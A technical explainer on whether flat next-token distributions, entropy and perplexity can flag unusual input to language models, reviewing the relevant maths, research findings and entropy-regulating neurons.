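# Next-token probabilities as a check for unusual input to language models

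## The next-token distribution and how its shape is measured

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The system picks a continuation according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities at each step form the next-token distribution. It may be peaked, with nearly all of the probability on a single continuation, or flat, with the probability spread over hundreds or thousands.

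Some researchers use that shape as a quick test for out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning input unlike the model's training data. They reason that a model should spread its probability over more tokens when text is unfamiliar, so an unusually flat distribution would be a warning. The test takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the distribution anyway. Its results are easy to misread, though, partly because researchers use similar names for two different quantities, the shape of the distribution and the probability it gave to the text that actually followed.

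### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and that its tokens average 4.79 characters in ordinary web text. Every model family cuts text differently, so per-token figures from different models are not directly comparable. The paper therefore converts to per-character figures when it compares models.

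Given the tokens so far, the network produces one number for each entry in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and they do not add up to anything in particular, so a further step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Stanford's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, works through a toy case with a vocabulary of four words. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

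The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable, and a lead of 5 makes it 148 times as probable. Small changes in the logits can therefore change the probabilities a lot. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives this as a reason why a softmax rarely produces a uniform distribution, even on strange input.

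Users can also change the shape with a setting called temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At temperature 1 the four probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5 they become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02, and at 0.1 "all" has 0.95 and "the" has nearly all the rest. High temperatures make the probabilities more equal. At 10 they lie between 0.23 and 0.27, and at 100 each rounds to 0.25. The model and the text are the same in every case, so anyone using the shape to judge the text has to keep the temperature fixed, normally at 1.

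### Entropy, effective choices and maximum probability

The usual measure of flatness is entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The value of −ln pᵢ is near zero for a probable token and grows as the token becomes less probable. Entropy is the average of −ln pᵢ over the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Some papers, including one by Scheibner and colleagues, use base 2 and report entropy in bits. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

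*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) defines entropy as above and gives its range as 0 to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, a standard result that *Distribution Prompting* (2025) also derives. This is because moving a little probability from a more likely token to a less likely one raises the entropy, and this can be done until all the probabilities are equal. A uniform distribution over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has an entropy of ln 50,257 = 10.8 nats, and one over OLMo 2's vocabulary has 11.5. In the four-word example, the maximum is 1.39 nats, and the distribution has 1.21 nats at temperature 1, 0.19 at temperature 0.1 and 1.38 at temperature 10.

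Nats are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into an effective number of choices:

N = e^H

The exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of choices, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. A fair six-sided die has an entropy of ln 6, so it has six effective choices. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, apply the same idea to whole outputs. They average the entropy over the length of a generated text, exponentiate the average, and call the result the branching factor.

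An even simpler measure is maximum probability, max pᵢ, the probability of the most likely token. Hendrycks and Gimpel used its counterpart in classifiers, the probability of the most likely label, as their baseline score for detecting unusual input. The weakness of maximum probability is that it ignores how the remaining probability is distributed among the other tokens.

Suppose distribution A puts 0.5 on each of two tokens. Distribution B puts 0.5 on one token and divides the other 0.5 evenly among 1,000 others, so that each of those has 0.0005. The maximum probability is 0.5 in both. The entropies are

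H(A) = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69 nats

H(B) = −(0.5 ln 0.5) − 1,000 × (0.0005 ln 0.0005) = 0.35 + 3.80 = 4.15 nats

and the effective numbers of choices are 2 and about 63. (B gives some probability to 1,001 tokens. The figure of 63 is so much lower because one of them carries half the weight.) A detector based on maximum probability would score A and B the same, although A is close to a coin toss and B is a coin toss between one word and a large part of the dictionary.

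Besides maximum probability, Hendrycks and Gimpel tried scoring inputs by the distribution's divergence from a uniform one, which equals the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy. The two scores gave highly correlated detection results. But their classifiers chose among at most a hundred labels, and a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 or 100,000 tokens can have a much longer tail, like B's.

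The tail also matters for anyone who gets probabilities from a commercial service. These services report log probabilities, and raising e to a log probability gives the probability. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the 20 most probable tokens at the time of writing. It assigns all the missing probability to one artificial token, "other", and expects the computed entropy to be slightly too low. The error is slight for a peaked distribution but large for B. B's top 20 tokens hold 0.5095 of the probability and "other" receives 0.4905, which gives an entropy of 0.77 nats instead of the true 4.15. A still has 0.69, so the two distributions look almost alike. With 20 tokens plus "other", the computed entropy of any distribution is at most ln 21, or 3.04 nats.

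### What the model expected and what came

The model computes the distribution at a position before it reads the next token. Entropy, effective number of choices and maximum probability therefore describe the prediction and don't depend on which token follows. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses "token entropy" as shorthand but stresses that the value belongs to the distribution at a position. The same token can have a quite different entropy elsewhere in the text.

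Surprisal describes the outcome. If the token that came is x, its surprisal is

s = −ln p(x)

In distribution B, the surprisal is 0.69 nats if the favoured token comes next and 7.60 nats if one of the thousand others does. The entropy is 4.15 nats in either case. It is called the expected surprisal because it is the average of the two surprisals, each weighted by its probability of one half.

Entropy and surprisal can differ widely. A distribution with 0.999 on one token and 0.001 on another has an entropy of only 0.008 nats, but if the improbable token arrives, its surprisal is 6.91 nats. A check based only on the distribution's shape would miss this, while one based on surprisal would detect it. Some methods subtract entropy from surprisal to measure how surprising the token was relative to what the model expected. Entropy is also available earlier. At the end of a user's prompt, the model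 already has a distribution for the next token, so its entropy can be computed immediately, but there is no surprisal until a token follows.

Surprisal is also more directly connected to training than entropy is. As the Stanford slides explain, the loss that training minimises is the negative log probability of the true next word, which is its surprisal. The loss has no term for entropy, so predictions become flatter or more peaked only as a by-product of giving the right tokens in the training text more probability.

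Perplexity sums up surprisal over a text of n tokens:

PPL = exp((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, their surprisals are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11 nats, the mean is 1.03, and the perplexity is 2.8. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, on 925 stories that people had posted on Reddit. They found a mean surprisal of 2.56 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 13.

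Perplexity and the effective number of choices are both e raised to an average, and some authors call both "perplexity". Calculating the effective number of choices requires only the model's prediction, while calculating perplexity also requires a text. Perplexity can be high because the model predicted flatly or because it predicted sharply and was wrong. The distinction matters much less when a model samples its own text, since Yang and colleagues show that mean surprisal and mean entropy then converge as the output grows longer. This convergence is not guaranteed for text from another source.

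### The normal spread of entropy

An entropy of 2 nats is hard to interpret without knowing the model's usual entropy. Wang and colleagues give the most detailed count. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answer questions from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They sampled at temperature 1 with the model's long reasoning mode on and computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 at only 20%. They write "log" without a base, which in this literature usually means the natural logarithm. If so, 0.672 corresponds to almost exactly two effective choices, and the model was less uncertain than a coin toss at four out of five positions.

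Other measurements on reasoning text are similarly lopsided. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined two large collections of worked mathematics and found that the 0.5% of tokens with the highest entropy started at about 1.55 in one and 1.60 in the other, or roughly five effective choices if these values are also in nats. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. The average entropy of such a text mostly reflects its few uncertain positions. Villani and colleagues, who aim to catch false statements in a model's answers, therefore score the maximum entropy in an answer together with the mean.

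Wang and colleagues found high average entropy at words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", where an argument can change direction, and low entropy at word endings and inside formulas or code. They interpret the high-entropy positions as forks in the reasoning. Others disagree with this interpretation, though the dispute does not affect the measurements. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews the work and finds no agreement on whether high entropy in reasoning text marks real forks or plain uncertainty.

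It does not carry over to text that people wrote. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's predictions on FineWeb, a collection of web documents. The values varied widely, and a non-negligible number of contexts were above 5. If that figure is in nats, it is equivalent to choosing among about 150 equally likely tokens. These are ordinary documents, since web pages are the main source of text that language models learn from. An entropy of 2 nats would be in the top 0.5% in the mathematics collections, but it is lower than the mean surprisal that Zhong et al. measured on Reddit stories.

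Entropy also depends on position in the text. Scheibner and colleagues fed web text to OLMo 2 1B and found that a cluster of near-zero entropies grew as the preceding context got longer, while the remaining entropies drifted slowly downwards. The branching factor that Yang and colleagues measured usually fell over the course of an answer, and it was lower throughout in models that had undergone post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. "Flat" and "peaked" are therefore useful only as relative terms, meaning high or low entropy compared with what the same model produces at comparable positions in ordinary text.

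A detector built on any of these quantities can be judged by its AUROC and its false positive rate. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen unusual input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly flags at a given cut-off. By Wang's figures, flagging every position above 0.672 would give a false positive rate of 20% on Qwen3-8B's ordinary mathematical reasoning. Raising the cut-off to 1.6 would lower the rate to about half a percent on the mathematics collections, but the same rule would probably raise false alarms constantly on everyday web pages.

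## What counts as an unusual input for a language model

If an image classifier is trained on photographs of dog breeds, it is easy to see what falls outside its training data. A cat does, for example, but the classifier still has to label it as a breed of dog because it has no other labels.

No visible boundary separates usual from unusual inputs to a language model. The tokenizer builds every text from the same fixed vocabulary, so only combinations of tokens can be new, and nearly all long combinations are new. At a mean surprisal of 2.56 nats per token, which Zhong and colleagues measured on Reddit stories, a typical stretch of 20 tokens has a probability of e⁻⁵¹, or roughly 1 in 10²². Dolma, an open collection of training text, holds about three trillion (3 × 10¹²) tokens, so it can contain only a tiny fraction of the 20-token stretches a person might plausibly write.

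Almost every prompt longer than a sentence or two is a new string, and models handle most such prompts well, so newness alone does not make an input out-of-distribution (OOD). For example, a language model was told that a "fnurzle" is a pink, round, noisy, corrugated and sparkly glass object 2.5 inches across, and was asked what would happen if the user dropped one in the living room. It is very unlikely that any document contains that question, but the model sensibly answered that the fnurzle would probably shatter and scatter its pieces. In contrast, a prompt that repeats "transom" 1,700 times and ends with a question mark seems plainly unusual, even though "transom" is an English word.

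### Four meanings of "out of distribution"

In the most literal sense, a text is OOD if it has a low probability under the process that produced the training data. This probability must be corrected for length, because adding tokens to a text can only lower it. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found that the raw probability of a sentence depended heavily on its length, so they used perplexity instead. The fnurzle question is mildly unusual by this standard, because its invented word and list of adjectives are improbable but its grammar and final question are routine. A model's estimate of a text's probability can also differ from the true probability. The transom prompt must be extremely rare in real documents, but a model may still give it a low perplexity because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict.

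Other researchers use "OOD" to mean that the text comes from a different source or deals with a different topic than the training data. For example, a model trained on newspapers might receive tweets. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that language models can lose performance abruptly when the change is severe, such as a switch to another language or to highly specialised jargon. In this sense, "OOD" describes a collection more than a single text, since a newspaper could have printed the same sentence as a given tweet. The fnurzle question is everyday English about a falling object, so its source is ordinary, while the transom prompt has no obvious source.

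It is also possible to look inside the model. On the way from tokens to logits, a network computes long lists of numbers called activations, which serve as its internal representation of the text. An input is OOD in this sense if its activations lie far from those of ordinary inputs. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, one of the detectors that Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) test in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. If h is the list of activations for the new input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations for ordinary inputs, the distance is

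d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The covariance scales the distance by the normal spread. If two independent activations have standard deviations of 10 units and 1 unit, a deviation of 5 units is unremarkable in the first (half a standard deviation) but large in the second (five). A reader can't tell from the fnurzle and transom prompts alone how far out they lie, because the distance depends on the model, the layer of the network and the ordinary texts used for comparison.

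Safety researchers often define "OOD" by the model's behaviour, so an input is OOD if what the model learned in training fails to carry over to it. The fnurzle question is in distribution by this definition, because the model answered it sensibly. The transom prompt is hard to classify, because it has no agreed correct reply. This definition is the closest to what users care about, but they can apply it only after the model has answered. They also need evidence besides the failure, because models make mistakes on familiar text too. For example, a model can learn a misconception well if thousands of web pages repeat it.

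### Changes of style and changes of content

To find out which kinds of change different detectors pick up, Arora and colleagues split the features of a text into semantic features, which help determine the right label for a task, and background features, which don't. A background shift occurs, for example, when a system trained to judge film reviews from IMDB receives book reviews from Goodreads. The word "book" replaces "movie", but words of praise such as "best" stay much the same. A semantic shift occurs, for example, when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for a meal voucher, which belongs to none of the classes the assistant learned.

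The split has a simple mathematical consequence. Write φₛ for the semantic features, φ_b for the background features and y for the label. Arora and colleagues assume that the two sets of features are independent and that the background has nothing to do with the label. Then

p(x) = p(φₛ) p(φ_b)

p(y | x) ∝ p(φₛ | y) p(y)

Because the probability of the label doesn't depend on the background, a pure background shift would change the text's probability but not an ideal classifier's confidence, however strange the style.

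To test this on real text, they trained GPT-2 further on one dataset and used its perplexity to detect texts from another. They also trained a classifier, RoBERTa, to do the first dataset's task. Some of their background shifts appear below. SST-2 contains short film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. In SNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

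| Training data | New data | AUROC of perplexity | Accuracy on training source | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 88.9% |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 90.1% | 67.5% |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 75.1% | 82.0% |

Perplexity separated Yelp reviews from SST-2 film reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on Yelp. When the classifier was trained on SNLI and tested on RTE, perplexity detected the change a little less well, but accuracy fell by more than 22 points. Text can therefore come from a clearly different source without reducing accuracy, and how easily perplexity detects a change is a poor guide to how much accuracy will fall.

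The detectors ranked in the opposite order on semantic shifts. When the training data covered the five most common categories of HuffPost news and the new data came from the other 36, perplexity had an AUROC of 60.2%, against 78.9% for the classifier's maximum probability. Both sets of articles came from the same website, so the style hardly changed.

The distinction is harder to apply to a language model in general use, because what counts as background depends on the task. For someone predicting what a dropped fnurzle will do, the glass is semantic and the colour is background, which may be why the strange combination does so little harm. But the model's task is to predict the next token, and style affects that as much as content does. The model's maximum next-token probability is therefore sensitive to style, unlike the classifier's maximum probability.

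### Unusual relative to which training

Most chatbots go through at least two kinds of training. Pretraining on an enormous amount of text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant. The same text can be common in one and absent from the other. A page from the middle of a nineteenth-century novel is ordinary pretraining text, but few users send one without a request attached. In their benchmark, Feng and colleagues define "unusual" relative to post-training, arguing that models acquire most of their safety behaviour there.

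Outsiders can rarely check either stage directly, since most developers don't release their training data. Researchers can get around this by training a small model on data they control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of typing errors. The researchers then added typos to a chosen percentage of the words, one typo per word. They kept every word the same length and made each character a token, so a typo could not also change how the tokenizer split the text. Typos are therefore outside this model's training data, but not outside a commercial model's, because the web is full of them.

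For a large model that somebody else trained, researchers usually use a proxy, most commonly the perplexity of the input under the model itself. They reason that a model that has learned its training data reasonably well should give low probability to text that is poorly represented in that data.

### Perplexity as a proxy, and its limits

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make the most extensive use of this proxy in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They tested whether a model still distinguishes true from false statements internally when the wording becomes less familiar. Their main tool was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict whether a statement is true from the model's activations at its last token. They used a linear probe and a non-linear one. In a third method, P(True), they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible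 answers.

The team ran ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets of true and false statements. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, "Yoda" word order, and machine translation into French and Spanish. For each altered version of a dataset, they calculated the average perplexity and the probe's AUROC for telling true statements from false ones. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score could not be due only to a probe trained on clean text failing to transfer.

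To test perplexity as a proxy for familiarity, they used OLMo, whose training data, Dolma, is public. They counted how often each six-token sequence in the statements occurred in Dolma, then compared the log of the average count with OLMo 7B Instruct's perplexity. The correlation was −0.69, so versions of the dataset whose sequences were more common in Dolma tended to have lower perplexity. This supports the proxy, but the correlation rests on just 12 points, each an average over one version of the same dataset. It doesn't show that perplexity can rank two individual prompts by familiarity.

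On the original statements of the simplest dataset, True-False, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The scores fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of a regression line, where a more negative number means a faster loss. These are their slopes for the non-linear probe on some of the models, with standard errors:

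| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −2.22 ± 0.92 | −1.77 ± 0.75 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 ± 0.17 | −0.38 ± 0.09 | −0.50 ± 0.19 | −0.49 ± 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.19 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |

The internal distinction degrades consistently in Llama and OLMo, but all four slopes for Gemma 3 4B are within about one standard error of zero, so the paper's conclusion that it does so across models is too broad. The units are also unclear, because the paper calls the slopes standardised, but a slope could not go below −1 if both variables were standardised in the usual way. It is therefore safest to use the slopes only as a rough comparison.

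Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis for OLMo with the Dolma counts in place of perplexity, and the probes again did worse on less familiar wording. The slopes were 0.91 for the non-linear probe and 0.36 for P(True), positive because a high count means familiar text. This decline was shallower than the one with perplexity, where OLMo's slopes were −1.37 and −0.54. Haller and colleagues describe it as steeper, but the perplexity slopes they quote appear to belong to Llama.

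Translating True-False into French and Spanish barely changed its average perplexity but hurt the non-linear probe more than such a small change would predict. Translation errors may explain some of the damage. Still, the text seems to have remained probable while the model's internal handling of it changed, which would make it "OOD" in one sense but not in another.

A topic's initial perplexity also did not show how well it would hold up when altered. With Llama 3.1 8B, electrical engineering questions had an average perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20, while high school US history questions had a perplexity of 6.3 and a slope of −1.80. The history questions were more than ten times as long, which may explain part of both differences, since a long passage gives the model more context for each prediction.

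### Whether improbable input leads to errors

In an earlier paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured how improbable text affects models' answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, 11 tasks, such as reversing a list of words or using a simple cipher. They used GPT-2 to estimate the probability of the inputs and correct outputs.

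They expected the output to matter more than the input. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer. But a model estimates that factor imperfectly, and when its estimate leaves more than one output possible, the second factor favours the more common sentence. An improbable input should cause errors mainly when the task depends on the model having been trained on that specific input.

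The results agreed, and input probability had little or no effect on most of the tasks where they varied it. It had a large effect in every model on recalling the birthdays of public figures, which nobody can work out from a name. It had a smaller effect when GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. The probability of the correct output had a much larger effect when GPT-4 decoded rot-13, where accuracy was 51% for probable outputs and 13% for improbable ones.

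The frequency of the task mattered too. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly with each of the three shifts that are most common online (1, 3 and 13 places), and less than 3% with any other. A message shifted by 12 places looks no stranger than one shifted by 13, and the method for decoding it is just as simple. GPT-4 lacked training on the 12-place shift, so a check on how odd the message looks could easily miss the reason for the failure.

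In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks was much smaller than in the older models and appeared mainly on harder versions of the tasks. The researchers didn't repeat the test of input probability. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so GPT-4's 21% and 11% may not hold for a current system.

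## Why an unfamiliar input might flatten the prediction

People who treat a flat prediction as a warning rely, often without spelling it out, on a short argument about training:

1. Training rewards a confident prediction only where the context is informative about the next token.
2. An unfamiliar context gives the model less information that it can use.
3. With less to use, the model falls back on a broad default prediction.
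4. Therefore an unfamiliar input produces a flat next-token distribution.

The first premise follows almost directly from the mathematics of training. The next two are empirical, and much of the evidence for them comes from classifiers. The argument also goes from unfamiliar input to a flat prediction, but anyone using the check has to infer unfamiliar input from a flat prediction. That inference can be wrong because ordinary text can produce flat predictions too.

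### The original evidence from classifiers

The check comes from experiments that Hendrycks and Gimpel published in 2016. They trained a simple classifier to decide whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative, then gave it customer reviews of products and snippets by professional film critics. The classifier's maximum probability was usually lower on these than on IMDB reviews, and this probability separated the two groups with an AUROC of 94%.

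Hendrycks and Gimpel found a weaker signal in a program that labels parts of speech, which they had trained on Wall Street Journal newswire. The AUROC was 80% for tweets and only 61% for weblogs. They note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data, which partly explains the lower score.

A third experiment tested a classifier for handwritten digits on random noise. The most likely digit had a probability of 91% on average, whereas a completely flat prediction would have given each of the ten digits 10%. The AUROC for separating noise from real digits was still 90%, because real digits usually got an even higher maximum probability. For a classifier with 100 labels, the mean maximum probability on noise was 77%, compared with 1% for a uniform prediction.

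Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that prediction probabilities are misleading in isolation but informative when compared with those for ordinary inputs. A language model's entropy value is therefore of little use until the user compares it with the values for a baseline set of ordinary inputs of similar kind and length.

### What training rewards

Let qᵢ be the true probability that token i follows a certain context, and pᵢ the probability that the model gives it. The model's expected surprisal at that position is

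−Σᵢ qᵢ ln pᵢ = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution, which the model can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. The best prediction therefore matches the true distribution, including how flat it is.

Training penalises a model for being more confident or more cautious than the true probabilities justify. Suppose two tokens are equally likely to come next. A model that gives each of them 0.5 has an expected surprisal of 0.69 nats, while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has 2.31. If the true probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01, a model that matches them has an expected surprisal of 0.06 nats, while one that gives each token 0.5 still has 0.69.

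The training loss covers only contexts that occur in the training text, so it doesn't directly require a flat prediction on unfamiliar text. Even in the training text, most long contexts occur only once, and for a single occurrence the lowest loss comes from putting all the probability on the token that followed. A model learns to spread probability over several tokens because it uses the same weights for many similar contexts with different continuations. Whether it also does this on text unlike any of those contexts depends on how the network generalises.

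### Whether unfamiliar input carries less usable information

An unfamiliar input can still be informative. Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise from places such as restaurants and trains to speech recordings. The noise more than doubled the errors of one speech-recognition network, and the AUROC of maximum probability was at least 98% for every kind of noise. A second network, with a different design, misclassified 29.7% of the clean sound frames and 30.4% of the distorted ones, and its AUROC ranged from 68% to 94%. The networks differed in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the result suggests that confidence falls much more when a change destroys information the network needs than when the input merely sounds different.

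*Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, a short informal post, makes a similar distinction between three kinds of input: those from which a model can extract nothing relevant, those with extreme features, and those that mix familiar features in a new way. It links a return to baseline behaviour only to the first kind. The post contains no experiments, but the distinction is useful for text. The question about the dropped fnurzle mixes familiar features in a new way, and the model could use nearly every word of it.

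Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of information inside image classifiers in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They rotated handwritten digits by increasing angles and added increasing amounts of noise to small photographs. At each layer, a network multiplies its activations by a matrix of weights. The activations for ordinary images lay mostly in the few directions that the weights amplify, but the more an image was altered, the more its activations lay outside those directions. The products therefore shrank in the later layers, so the output depended mainly on the biases, which are constants that the network adds regardless of the input.

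The same paper reports exceptions. When the researchers altered digits to fool the classifier, the activations grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved away from the default. Another network estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the default, but adding impulse noise, which scatters isolated specks over the image, moved them away and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise was unfamiliar but still resembled a feature the network used to estimate age.

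The second premise therefore holds for only some unfamiliar inputs. It is especially doubtful for text, because a strange document usually consists of ordinary words and may contain patterns that make the next token easy to predict.

### The default is the unigram distribution

Kang and colleagues found that when an input gives a network little information to use, its predictions tend towards a constant, the best guess it could make without seeing the input. They trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs. They measured how much each test set differed from the training data by training a separate small model to tell the two apart. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the constant.

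What the constant is depends on the loss. With log loss, which is the mean surprisal of the correct labels, it can be derived in a few lines. Let fᵢ be the share of training examples with label i, and cᵢ the probability that a constant prediction gives to that label. The average loss is

L(c) = −Σᵢ fᵢ ln cᵢ, where Σᵢ cᵢ = 1

Adding a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each cᵢ to zero gives

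−fᵢ / cᵢ + λ = 0, so cᵢ = fᵢ / λ

Both the fᵢ and the cᵢ add up to 1, so λ is 1 and cᵢ = fᵢ. The best constant prediction is the overall frequency of each label, known as the marginal distribution.

A language model's labels are the tokens that come next, so its best constant prediction is the unigram distribution, which is each token's frequency in the training text. This distribution is not uniform, because common tokens such as "the" and the comma get far more probability than rare ones. Kang and colleagues tested only classifiers and networks that predict quantities, so applying their result to language models is an inference.

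How flat is the unigram distribution? Token frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the r-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, fitted the exponent α to the 5,000 most common tokens in several datasets. They found 0.918 for Wikipedia articles and 1.114 for stories from a Reddit writing forum. Extending an ideal power law over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives these approximate entropies, which are calculations and not measurements:

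| Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10.8 | 50,257 |
| Power law, α = 0.918 | 8.4 | 4,400 |
| Power law, α = 1 | 7.6 | 1,900 |
| Power law, α = 1.114 | 6.3 | 550 |

A model that fell back completely on the unigram distribution would thus have an entropy roughly 2.4 to 4.5 nats below the maximum. With α = 1, its most likely token would have a probability of about 9%. Its prediction would still be flat by ordinary standards, since Zhong and colleagues measured a mean surprisal of only 2.56 nats on Reddit stories. But a check that flagged only nearly uniform distributions would miss even a complete fallback.

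Kang and colleagues' only experiment on text is weak support for any of this. They trained DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models), to classify Amazon reviews, and tested it on reviews by other users. To make the shift larger, they kept only the reviews it misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on ordinary inputs, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction towards the default.

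### Neurons that adjust confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the predictions of Pythia 410M, a small model with public training data, with the unigram distribution of that data. Over 10,000 tokens of web text, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to the unigram distribution. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a peaked prediction gives almost no probability to most common tokens, so it must be far from the unigram distribution. The paper's experiments on individual neurons, the units in a network's layers, are more informative because they show how a model can change its confidence.

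Just before a transformer computes its logits, it normalises its final list of activations, x. In many models this step is LayerNorm:

LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the model then applies a learned scale and shift. The unembedding matrix turns the result into one logit for each token. In GPT-2 Small, it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional input space have almost no effect on any logit.

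Some neurons in the last layer add large values in these directions. Stolfo and colleagues study these neurons, which earlier researchers had named "entropy neurons". Such a neuron has little direct effect on the logits, but it increases the variance of x. LayerNorm then divides each component by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together, much as they do when a user raises the temperature. If the divisor doubled, the probabilities in the four-word example would change from 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 to 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 (ignoring the learned shift). The words would keep their order, and the entropy would rise from 1.21 to 1.34 nats.

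To test this explanation, the researchers ablated neurons by holding their activations at their average values, so that they couldn't respond to the input. They measured the effect on the loss twice, once normally and once with LayerNorm's divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. About 80% of the effect passed through LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% did in Pythia and Gemma.

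One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model's top prediction is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. Its largest reported effect was on repeated text. Researchers gave the model 100-token passages, each repeated once, and kept the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level during the second copy. The entropy of the model's predictions on that copy fell by up to 70%. On natural text with shorter repetitions, it fell by at most 20%.

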